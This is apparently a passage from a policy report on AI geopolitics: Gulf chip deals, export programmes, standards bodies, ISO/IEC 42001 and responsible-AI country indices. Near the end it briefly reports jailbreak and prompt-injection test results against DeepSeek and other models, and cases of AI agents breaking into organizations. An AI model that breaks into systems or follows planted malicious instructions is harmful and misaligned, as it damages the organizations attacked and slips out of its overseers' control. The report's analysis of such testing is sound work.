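The promise not to leak chips to China constrains both governments, the UAE more visibly. G42 gave up Huawei equipment that it had chosen to buy, and Abu Dhabi risks losing its chip supply if inspectors catch it breaking the promise. In the signalling model, *b*, *p* and *k* are all large. The constraint mainly serves Washington, because it keeps chips from China and keeps customers loyal to American companies. It also serves Gulf rulers, who get more computing power by accepting it, and it slows AI development only in China.

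The penalty may become less credible as the two sides grow more dependent on each other. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and hosts American military bases. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, for $500 million, and in October 2026 Democrats in Congress were asking whether the purchase had influenced the chip approvals. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, an American think tank, sees a "lock-in effect" that would make a full reversal hard even under Democrats. In November the US government approved 300,000 chips for Qatar, two-thirds of them for American-owned data centres.

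Nobody with comparable power enforces the promise not to use AI against critics. Microsoft could in principle, and in September 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on its cloud. But it acted because of that reporting, and Emirati and Saudi journalists would risk prison for similar work. G42's planned tracking system could supply some of the missing evidence if it recorded which agencies used the chips and for what. Washington has asked to see how the chips are used so that it can keep China out, and it could make the Emirati police's access depend on the same condition.

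## Selling AI abroad and setting standards on a reputation for responsibility

In the Gulf, the US government decided which customers it trusted with American chips, but customers also have to judge their suppliers. A health ministry that buys an AI system can measure how fast it answers and how well it handles the local language, but it usually can't see how carefully the developer tested the system, who can read patients' questions, or whether a foreign government might order the supplier to cut off the service. Economists call a product a credence good when buyers can't judge part of its quality even after using it. Car repair is an example, because the owner often can't tell whether the car needed a new part. Buyers of such products rely partly on the seller's reputation, and an AI company's reputation abroad depends partly on its government.

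A reputation for responsibility can help a state's companies sell AI abroad. It can also help the state's engineers write the technical standards that other countries use to decide which AI is trustworthy.

### The American and Chinese offers

The US Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program on 21 October 2025 to promote American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on adversaries' technology, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. It offers packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security and applications. On 16 November 2026 the department named the first 33 groups of companies that will sell them. By then it had replaced "AI" in the programme's name with "SI", for "Super Intelligence". American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a menu, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called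 the United States the global leader in "trusted SI" (Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The groups get faster export licence reviews and help with federal financing, but no guaranteed contracts.

The selection criteria tie "trusted" to national security, cybersecurity and the American share of the hardware, which should normally be at least 51% by value, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*. Applicants also had to name their foreign competitors in each target market, and had a stronger case if American support could win a sale from a Chinese supplier. Mondaq's summary mentions no test of whether the models are safe or fair. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns that the government may simply approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

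On the day it named the groups, the Commerce Department also announced that it would require licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The department wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through these countries, but an Indonesian minister could reasonably conclude that the United States may change the terms of supply at any time.

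China offers developing countries open models, training and infrastructure, partly through its new cooperation organization in Shanghai. Anyone can run and modify an open model because its developer publishes the weights. In *China’s Approach to AI Development and Governance*, Ren (2025) argues that open models give poorer countries a better chance to benefit from AI. In *From innovation to deployment*, Wu (2025) expects China's affordable, ready-to-use systems to appeal even to European cities. Both work at Fudan University in Shanghai and are broadly sympathetic to China's approach, but Wu concedes that China's promises of fair technology transfer lack concrete mechanisms.

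Open models solve part of the buyer's problem. A ministry can run one on its own computers, which keeps patients' data in the country, and nobody can take its copy away. But the ministry still can't see what data the developer used for training, and its own tests may miss a fault that only unusual inputs reveal.

### The Brussels effect

The EU has few large AI companies of its own, but it hopes that foreign ones will follow its rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. She expects it when five conditions hold:

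- The EU market is too large for companies to give up.
- The EU has officials who can enforce its rules.
- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, unlike capital.
- Companies find one worldwide version of a product cheaper than several.

Foreign governments may then copy the rules, often because their exporters already comply and want domestic competitors to do the same.

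The size of the EU market doesn't always lead companies to apply EU rules worldwide. When the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers around the world. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted that parts of the AI Act would spread beyond the EU, especially through the high-risk systems of large American companies. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued the same year that this spread would be limited. A company that screens job applicants in Chicago, for example, can build a system for American employers alone. Companies can also withhold products from the EU, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, citing uncertainty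 about the rules.

South Korea's AI law resembles the EU's in some ways, such as its special duties for "high-impact" systems. It took effect in January 2026, almost two years before the EU's delayed duties for high-risk systems are due to apply. The delay weakens the Brussels effect, the tendency of companies to follow EU rules worldwide, because companies have little reason to adopt duties everywhere that don't yet apply in Europe.

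The Brussels effect depends mainly on the size of the EU market, so it could work even if nobody trusted European AI. The Commission's hope that ethical AI would be a competitive advantage depends on buyers preferring European products because of the rules, and there is little public evidence that buyers have paid extra for such products.

### What buyers have chosen

Surveys can't establish how much a reputation for responsibility matters to buyers, because buyers can say they value trust without having to pay for it. Their purchases are better evidence, but price and performance often explain those purchases as well as reputation does.

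In November 2025 AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, released a language model for Southeast Asia built on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It had previously built on models from Meta and Google. Qwen handled the region's languages well and could run on an ordinary laptop. The programme chose a Chinese model even though Singapore has endorsed the US-led declaration on military AI. A month earlier Brian Chesky, the head of the American company Airbnb, had said that its customer-service system relied heavily on Qwen because the model was good, fast and cheap.

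China's vice-minister for industry, Xin Guobin, also attributed the popularity of Chinese open models abroad to technical breakthroughs and good value for money, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸工信部副部長：中國已經有近200項人工智慧關鍵標準成功研製*. Microsoft estimated in early 2026 that people in Africa used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek two to four times as much as people elsewhere, partly because it was free. Microsoft sells competing services, so it has an interest in warning about DeepSeek's spread, but its explanation agrees with Xin's.

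Financing and marketing matter in selling larger systems. In 2019 Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin of CSIS, a Washington think tank, counted 73 agreements in 52 countries for Huawei's "Safe City" systems, which combine cameras with software for the police. Chinese state loans paid for some of them. Huawei advertised a 46% fall in crime in the parts of Kenya its system covered, but Kenyan police reported a much smaller fall in Nairobi and an increase in Mombasa.

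Some governments want AI that makes repression easier, for example by identifying protesters, and a seller's reputation for restraint is unlikely to win them over. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, finds that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. It finds no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. Autocracies may also have bought from China because American suppliers refused them or because Chinese products were cheaper.

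Governments sometimes reject an AI supplier because they distrust it. In February 2025 Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices, and several South Korean ministries blocked it. They were worried about where their data would go, not whether the model might help someone build a weapon. These cases suggest that governments exclude suppliers they distrust from sensitive work and otherwise choose mostly on price and performance.

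### How a technical standard is made

A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as the dimensions of a shipping container or a method for measuring a model's errors. Most are voluntary. But World Trade Organization rules direct governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, so a voluntary standard can later shape the law in many countries.

Most international AI standards come from a joint committee of two bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each country has one member, usually its national standards body. The main steps, which the Bureau of Indian Standards outlines for its own experts, are as follows:

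1. **Proposal.** A member proposes a standard, and the others vote on whether to start work.
2. **Working draft.** Experts in a working group write the text. Many of them work for companies with an interest in the result.
3. **Committee draft.** National members comment, and the experts revise.
4. **Final votes.** The standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

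Sponsors have the most influence while experts are writing the working draft, because national members usually amend an existing text rather than start again. The joint committee, SC 42, has an American secretariat, according to ISO. Its chairman, Wael Diab, was a senior director at Huawei when the committee began meeting in 2018. By December 2025 Chinese experts led two of its five working groups, on data and on computing methods, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards from Beijing.

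The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, gives governments more control. Its members are states, though companies can pay to take part and often write the drafts. Most technical texts pass after a four-week online consultation if nobody objects, while those that could affect regulation go to governments for formal approval. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including the telecoms firm ZTE and the camera maker Dahua, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition. Many developing countries adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the staff to write their own.

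A standard for trustworthy AI can favour its sponsor without mentioning a product. Suppose a draft requires every system to record its decisions in a format that the sponsor's software already uses, and that the sponsor may have patented. The requirement makes systems easier to audit, but competitors have to rewrite their software while the sponsor is already selling its own. Other companies try to prevent this. At a Chinese workshop in April 2026, a draft on programming different makes of AI chip drew overwhelmingly negative comments because many major chip producers could not meet its requirements, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026).

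Chinese officials and companies openly discuss the commercial value of standards. At a symposium in Beijing that month, officials and experts from Huawei, Alibaba and other companies concluded that standards had become critical for entering overseas markets. American companies send engineers to standards committees for much the same reason.

### China's claim to have led 78 standards

On 24 November 2026 China's market regulator said that the country had "spearheaded the development" of 78 international AI standards, in the words of Global Times, a state newspaper. China has led the development of 29 of these, which are general standards, and has coordinated work on the other 49, which are for particular industries (付 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). Most of *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (王 2026) also describes development work, although its headline refers to "formulating" standards, which makes it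 sound as if China wrote 78 finished ones.

Leading a standard usually means proposing it or supplying the expert who manages the draft. Neither role lets a country publish a text that other members reject. For example, experts from 16 countries are working on a Chinese-led standard for the use of AI in running cities, and so far members have only approved the project. Members had also approved work on guidance on the risks of generative AI, another of China's main examples, but it was still unpublished in December 2025, according to SESEC.

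The regulator's published figures don't include how many of the 78 are finished. According to SESEC, by December 2025 Chinese experts in SC 42 had led six published documents and were working on five more. Only two of the six were full international standards. Two were technical specifications, which need less agreement, and two were technical reports, which set no requirements. 付 also mentions one published standard on predicting when industrial machines need maintenance and two on water management. That makes nine published documents, if all of them belong to the 78. There may be others, since many of the industry standards come from other committees.

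Even six is a substantial contribution, since it means Chinese experts had led about one in eight of the 45 standards and related documents that SC 42 had published by spring 2026 (iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*). One of the six, on managing the quality of training data, has become a reference for assessing compliance with EU rules, according to a Chinese official whom 付 quotes. But leading a standard doesn't oblige China to use it. SESEC reports that experts from Alibaba Cloud were helping to draft the international guidance on generative AI while preparing a Chinese standard on the same subject. They planned to keep the framework but change the technical requirements so much that the Chinese text would not count as an adoption of the international one.

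### ISO/IEC 42001: certifying the process

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization, in December 2023. It requires an organization to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping records of where data came from, and the organization may leave some out if it explains why. An outside auditor checks the system and can issue a certificate, usually valid for three years with yearly follow-up checks.

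The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate or test the AI itself. A company whose software for sorting job applications wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants could earn the certificate, and so could one whose software wrongly rejects 5%, if each has measured its errors, decided what it will accept, recorded its reasons and put a manager in charge. An auditor might question the decision to accept 20%, but no figure in the standard rules it out.

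Buyers can still learn something from the certificate, because a company that never measures its errors should fail the audit. A large organization also can't manage every AI system by a single numerical limit. But holders often advertise the certificate as proof of responsible AI, a much broader claim. Saudi Arabia's SDAIA, which also builds surveillance systems, announced that it had obtained the certificate in 2024. Anthropic obtained it in January 2025 and disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. The certificate may not have covered those tests, but a buyer who took it as a guarantee of safe conduct would have been wrong.

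Research on older management standards suggests that certification can improve companies' conduct but can also reward them for appearances. In 2005 Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that American factories that joined ISO 14001, a similar standard for environmental management, reduced their pollution more than others did. In 2006 Ann Terlaak and Andrew King found that American factories grew faster after earning the ISO 9000 quality certificate, and that better operations did not explain the growth. The benefit was greater where buyers had more difficulty learning about their suppliers. Foreign governments that buy AI have a similar difficulty, so a certificate could bring sales even to a supplier that changes little to get it.

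European standards bodies are drafting a separate quality-management standard for the AI Act because the EU needs something more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 for high-risk AI. The new standard is meant to protect the health, safety and rights of people affected by a product, while ISO/IEC 42001 gives an organization more freedom to choose its own aims.

### When buyers can discipline a state

Foreign buyers have sometimes punished a state's conduct by taking their business elsewhere. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's, and a Brazilian official told Reuters that the spying had ruined the American bid. The Swedish jets were also cheaper and came with more technology transfer, so Brazil might have chosen them anyway. In 2014 the German government ended a contract with the American telecoms company Verizon,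 citing concerns about American surveillance.

American technology companies feared losing more customers and publicly asked their government to limit surveillance. In January 2014 President Obama extended some privacy protections to foreigners, partly in response to pressure from allies. The surveillance continued, but commercial losses had given powerful domestic companies a reason to side with foreign critics. An AI safety scandal could give American or Chinese companies the same reason if it cost them large contracts.

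Pressure from buyers depends on their finding out about misconduct and being harmed by it themselves. Brazil learned of the spying from a leak, which AI buyers can't count on. A government that uses imported cameras against its critics is getting what it wanted from the purchase, and the people it watches have no say in the contract.

Buyers also need other suppliers they can switch to, as in Burnat and Davidson's model. A full American package is harder to leave because its chips, models and applications come from the same group of companies. A ministry can more easily replace a Chinese open model it has downloaded, but the developer may lose nothing, since the ministry never paid for the model. Buyers would have more influence if they bought the parts separately and made payment depend on tests they could run themselves.

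## Country rankings of responsible AI and what they measure

A country ranking grades a whole state, unlike a certificate, which covers one organization, and a minister can repeat the grade in one sentence. For example, Jordan ranks 49th in the world for responsible AI, and Saudi Arabia ranks 11th for AI safety. Both rankings come from composite indices, which combine many measurements into one score.

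### What the main indices cover

Of the six main indices, only the Global Index on Responsible AI is chiefly about responsibility. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the index's second edition, and *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. The researchers look for government policies that protect people from harmful AI and for evidence that anyone carries them out.

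Three of the other rankings measure capacity. According to the Lebanese bank Credit Libanais, the Government AI Readiness Index rates how well a government could use AI to benefit the public. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes Stanford's comparison of national AI research, investment and policy. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) rates how prepared an economy is to adopt AI.

The last two indexes come from Beijing. Yi Zeng, who helps lead China's network of AI safety institutes, also leads the AGILE Index, which rates countries' AI governance. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covers more countries than the 14 in the first edition. Zeng's centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences also helped produce a companion index on AI safety.

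| Index | Publisher and funding | Countries | Indicators and weights | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Index on Responsible AI, 2026 | Global Center on AI Governance, South Africa; mainly Canadian and British public money | 135 | 38; policy 60%, civil society 10%, wider conditions 30% | Researchers' survey of public documents, plus outside datasets |
| Government AI Readiness Index, 2025 | Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that advises governments | 195 | 69, in six pillars | Desk research and outside datasets |
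| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford University; Google and OpenAI have supported its AI Index | 36 | 42, in eight pillars; experts set the weights and users can change them | Public data |
| AGILE Index, 2025 | Research centres in Beijing | 40 | 43, in four pillars | Policies, research output and risk records |
| Global Index for AI Safety, 2025 | Research centres in Beijing | 40 | Six pillars | Policies, institutions, research and incident records |
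| AI Preparedness Index, 2023 data | IMF, which its member states fund | 174 | Four areas with equal weight | Statistics from other international bodies |

Three of the indices give these scores for the report's main cases, with Germany representing the EU. The Oxford Insights scores are from the 2024 edition, the last before Oxford Insights changed its method.

| Index | United States | China | Germany | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
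|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI, out of 100 | 53.3 (27th) | 43.6 (42nd) | 69.0 (6th) | 38.5 (55th) | 33.4 (67th) |
| Government readiness, out of 100 | 87.0 (1st) | 72.0 (23rd) | 76.9 (8th) | 75.7 (13th) | 72.4 (22nd) |
| IMF preparedness, out of 1 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The United States ranks first on readiness but 27th on responsibility, and the UAE ranks 13th and 55th. The UAE's highest rank is on Stanford's tool, where it came fifth in the 2024 release, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In the 2025 release, the United States scored 78.60 and China 36.95, according to AIgazine's *US tops 2025 AI rankings with 78.60 score as 36 countries compete*. A government can therefore choose the index that suits it, and few listeners will ask what that index measures.

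### How a composite index is built

The makers first choose indicators and collect a figure for each country. The figures come in different units, so the makers rescale them, usually with the formula

score = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value) × 100

They then multiply each score by a weight and add up the results.

In an invented example, a ranking scores countries A and B out of 100 on three measures. For AI policies, 20 published policies earn full marks. A has published 18 and B has published 10, so A scores 90 and B scores 50. For enforcement, 50 completed investigations earn full marks. A's regulator has completed 10 and B's has completed 40, so A scores 20 and B scores 80. Both score 60 for digital infrastructure.

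| Weights for policies, enforcement and infrastructure | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 54 + 4 + 12 = 70 | 30 + 16 + 12 = 58 |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 18 + 12 + 12 = 42 | 10 + 48 + 12 = 70 |

The two countries have swapped places, although neither has changed anything. If infrastructure stays at 20%, A leads whenever policies are weighted above 48%. Adding up scores also allows a high score in one area to offset a failure in another. With the first set of weights, A would still score 66 if its regulator had never investigated anyone.

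Changing an index's weights can also change the order of real countries. If the three pillars of the Global Index on Responsible AI carried equal weight, India would score 43.3 and China 39.8, reversing their order. When Adeleke and colleagues recalculated the ranking under a range of similar assumptions, Norway always came first, while the United States ranged from 21st to 33rd and China from 40th to 72nd.

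### What earns points

The Global Index on Responsible AI has 17 policy indicators, on subjects such as children's rights and human oversight. A country can earn up to 22 points on each, 16 for its policy documents and 6 for government initiatives. The type of document is worth up to 12 of the 16 points. A guideline earns 7 and a draft earns 1. A binding document earns one point more than a non-binding one of the same type. Each initiative earns two points, for up to three initiatives. A training course can count as an initiative, so it can add twice as many points as making the policy binding.

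Whether a country's AI policies are binding has little effect on its final score. Making them all binding, without changing the type of document, would add at most 2.7 points out of 100, while going from the lowest share of low-carbon electricity to the highest would add 3. Replacing guidelines with legislation would add much more.

Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in only 55% of cases where a country had an active policy on a subject. To carry out their policies, 70 countries had run training courses or workshops, but only 28 had independent oversight bodies. The index does not measure whether any of this made AI less harmful. A government can therefore climb the ranking by producing more documents and running more courses, without changing what its agencies do.

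Germany ranks high partly because of the EU's AI Act, which produced 51 of the 76 gains in binding coverage since the first edition. Researchers stopped collecting evidence on 30 September 2025, before the Act's duties for high-risk systems applied, so EU members earned credit for some rules that nobody yet had to follow. The EU postponed those duties the following July.

### Readiness and wealth

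A government can be ready to use AI without being ready to restrain it. The Philippines scored 84.5 for policy capacity in the 2025 readiness index but only 57.76 overall, according to Context.ph's *Philippines climbs global Government AI ranking* (2026). Policy capacity means being able to design and carry out AI policies that fit a national vision, and that vision may be to adopt AI as fast as possible. The IMF's "regulation and ethics" area, one of four, mainly concerns how well a country's laws suit digital business and how effective its government is, so a country could do well there without having any rules about AI.

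Wealth raises scores in all of these indices, because rich countries have better networks, more researchers and more officials to write policies. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, developed economies average 55 and developing ones 27. Wider conditions make up 30% of the score. They include the rule of law, which affects whether anyone can enforce an AI policy, but they also include whether poor people can afford a phone. Kosovo scored zero for AI policy and Tajikistan 10.56, but Kosovo finished one place higher because its wider conditions were better. Seven of Kosovo's 15 figures for those conditions were missing, so the index's makers filled them in, normally from older data or from similar countries.

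### Misuse, military use and speed

The Global Index on Responsible AI subtracts points for misuse. Researchers looked for evidence that governments had used AI in seven unacceptable ways, including mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and use in armed conflict, and found it in 35 countries. A country loses 4% of its score for one category of misuse, 7% for two, 9% for three and 10% for four or more. Judging from the published scores, China lost 10%, Israel 9%, the United States and Germany 7% each, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia 4% each. Without its penalty, and with every other country's score unchanged, China would have ranked 35th instead of 42nd.

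Each category counts once, so the penalty is the same whether an army uses AI to select one target or thousands. Adams and colleagues concede that a country "engaged in serious violations may still score relatively well" on other measures. A policy that exempts defence and security keeps 90% of its document points. The other indices seem to cover military AI even less.

Secrecy also helps a government avoid the penalty, because researchers need public evidence to apply it. Journalists and courts in Germany can expose a police force's misuse of AI much more easily than anyone in Turkmenistan can, and Turkmenistan received no penalty. Russia isn't in the index, since its makers chose countries partly by where they could recruit researchers. The OECD instead scores governments' answers to a survey on their use of AI, but its *Adopting and governing AI in government* has no 2025 data for the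 United States or Germany because they did not take part.

None of the six indices seems to subtract points for developing AI too fast, and a state could raise its rank on at least two of them by speeding up development. Stanford's indicators include total private investment in AI, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024), and responsible AI is only one of the index's eight categories. The AGILE Index treats a country's level of AI development as one of its four pillars.

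### Advertising a rank

Saudi Arabia's 2020 national AI strategy aimed to put the kingdom among the world's top 15 countries in AI by 2030. In 2023 the state news agency announced that the kingdom ranked first in the world for government AI strategy. Government strategy was one component of an index by the British media company Tortoise, which ranked Saudi Arabia 31st overall.

Press reports also often drop the qualifications attached to these rankings. Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* reports the kingdom's place in the Beijing safety index. A summary by ABBL, a Luxembourg bankers' association, shows that the index's subtitle refers to "safety readiness", which is a weaker claim than safety. In the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), Zeng writes that the assessment doesn't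 seek to sort countries into "paragons or laggards".

Oxford Insights changed its method for the 2025 government AI readiness index, so a country's rise in rank alone can't show how much its government improved, or whether it improved at all. Kazakhstan gained 16 places, which Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan climbs global AI readiness ranking* attributed to stronger policies and infrastructure. The Philippines gained seven places, and China came sixth with a score of 75.55, according to *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025). China had been 23rd a year earlier.

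China has also begun to rank its own conduct. On 17 July 2026, the day Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a centre at the state-run Fudan University released a governance index there that put China second behind the United States. *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, said the data showed that China favoured balanced growth over "simply building more powerful AI", which is how the government describes its own policy.

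### How rankings change what states do

Rankings can change laws. In 2015 the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the annual US report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and also when it put them on a watch list. The United States could threaten to withhold some aid, but Kelley and Simmons argued that public comparison also exerts social pressure.

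The World Bank's Doing Business index shows how much pressure a ranking can put on governments. From 2003 the bank compared how easily a company could register, get a building permit or enforce a contract, and it eventually ranked 190 economies. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons found in 2019 that governments responded to the public ranks by changing regulations and reorganizing their bureaucracies. Prime Minister Narendra Modi set a target for India of reaching the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition. But in India the index covered only Delhi and Mumbai, so officials could raise the country's rank without helping companies anywhere else.

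States may also neglect what an index leaves out. James Bisbee and colleagues examined the UN's Millennium Development Goals, which set a target for primary schooling but not secondary. They found that governments shifted effort from secondary to primary schooling, especially where the public had less power to hold them to account. If an AI index counts published policies but not inspections, officials could similarly shift effort away from inspections.

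The World Bank suspended its Doing Business index in 2020 after discovering irregular data for China, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Azerbaijan. The 2018 edition ranked China 78th, but its correct rank was 85th. In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale reported that staff had changed China's figures under pressure from the bank's leaders, who were seeking support for an increase in the bank's capital. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive at the time, denied applying improper pressure. The bank then discontinued the index.

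Nothing public suggests that anyone has altered an AI index in this way, but some of the publishers have similar conflicts of interest. Oxford Insights advises governments and also ranks them. Britain and Canada help fund an index that ranked them 7th and 25th. Adeleke and colleagues archive their evidence and log every revision, which should make tampering easier to detect. They call their statistical check independent, but the main report thanks Daniela Benavente for its statistical review, and she also co-wrote the methodology.

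### The case for the indices

The Global Index on Responsible AI responds that without measurement, governments can keep making promises that nobody checks against their actions. Before the index, comparable evidence was scarce, especially outside Europe and North America. More than 160 researchers and other contributors assessed 376 policy documents and 828 government initiatives, using sources in their original languages. Many of their findings reflect poorly on governments. For instance, only 18% of countries have policies requiring public bodies to disclose the algorithms they use. Campaigners in countries without such a policy can cite the countries that have one.

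This defends the data well, but the single score less well. Adams and colleagues themselves used simple counts for most of their report, partly because combining variables into scores involves choices that readers may not see. Stanford addresses the same concern by letting users change the weights. In Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), its research director, Vanessa Parli, called this feature unique among national AI indices. But changing the weights can't supply missing information, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the standardized data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time don't exist.

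### How an index could measure constraint

An index of how much countries actually constrain AI would have to count what governments and companies stopped doing. It could record projects that reviewers delayed or cancelled, uses of AI that a government gave up after testing, and waivers from safety rules. It could also count investigations, the penalties that followed, and the oversight posts that a government had filled. If a legislature postponed a legal duty, the country would lose the points it had earned for enacting that duty.

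Even these figures would need interpretation. A regulator that issues no fines may be weak, or the companies it supervises may be obeying the law. Inspecting a random sample of AI systems, including those nobody had complained about, could help show which is true. Counting cancelled projects would also give ministries a reason to propose bad projects and then cancel them, so assessors would have to check whether each project had a budget and staff.

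Military AI would need its own score, so that a good data protection law couldn't make up for careless targeting. Where a programme is secret, the index could publish a range. If a state scored 70 out of 100 for civilian AI and nobody outside could examine its military AI, its overall score would be between 35 and 85 if the two had equal weight. To narrow that range, the government would have to let an outside inspector examine its military AI.

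## How the United States and China accuse each other of irresponsibility

No inspector can examine either country's military AI, so much of what the public hears about one country's systems comes from the other. On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models, "and they are dangerous". He added that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, 2026). In *AI for good* (2026), published by the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, Cui Yige accuses American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and putting up barriers to cooperation.

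### How blame makes speed look responsible

A government that calls its rival reckless looks careful by comparison. It also makes falling behind seem more dangerous than hurrying. Suppose two states are trying to build a very powerful AI system, and whichever finishes first might lose control of it. For the first state, the chance is 2% if it has been careful and 5% if it has hurried. It expects the rival to finish first half the time if it is careful, but only a fifth of the time if it hurries. If *r* is the chance that the rival would lose control, the total risk is

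careful: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × *r*

hurrying: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × *r*

Hurrying is safer whenever *r* is above 10%. A government that estimates *r* at 20% expects a total risk of 11% if it is careful and 8% if it hurries. It can therefore sincerely call hurrying the responsible choice.

If both governments reason this way and both are wrong about the other, they both hurry, and the winner has a 5% chance of losing control instead of 2%. So it matters a lot whether the accusations are true, and whether they are about *r* at all.

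### Washington's charges

The charges of surveillance and censorship are well documented. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app from Xinjiang and found that it prompted officers to investigate people for using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbours. China's rules require chatbots to refuse political questions. But a state can spy on its citizens and still run careful laboratories, so these facts are weak evidence about *r*.

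Weak safeguards bear more directly on the charge of irresponsibility. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American safety institute, published tests of three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one of the models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it censored its answers heavily in Chinese but much less in English.

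CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI exports, so it isn't a neutral judge. Outside tests support its finding about DeepSeek but not the idea that the problem is limited to Chinese models. In January 2025 researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on several models. DeepSeek's R1 failed to block any of them. Among American models, the share of successful attacks ranged from 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview to 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1. Companies have since replaced all these models, so neither CAISI's tests nor the outside ones show who is more careful now.

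The accusation that American companies press hardest is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese groups of distilling American models on an industrial scale. People's Daily Online lists Anthropic's complaint as a smear and puts "illegally" in quotation marks.

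Anthropic's figures are specific, and OpenAI has made similar complaints, so large-scale copying probably happened. But outsiders can't examine the account records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It is also unclear how much the copying improved the Chinese models, or whether it broke any law as well as Anthropic's terms of service. American companies have also taken material without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

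China uses AI for military purposes, as the United States charges and Chinese procurement notices show, but so does the United States. In June 2025 an American official made a more specific accusation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. That is harder to assess because the US government published no evidence that outsiders could check.

Bessent's claim about cyberattacks is false as he stated it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had used Claude, an American model, against about 30 organizations. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody in China had sent them.

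### Beijing's charges

The United States publishes its rules restricting chip sales to China, but the two governments disagree about the motive. Washington says it is protecting its security, while Beijing says Washington is holding back a competitor. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

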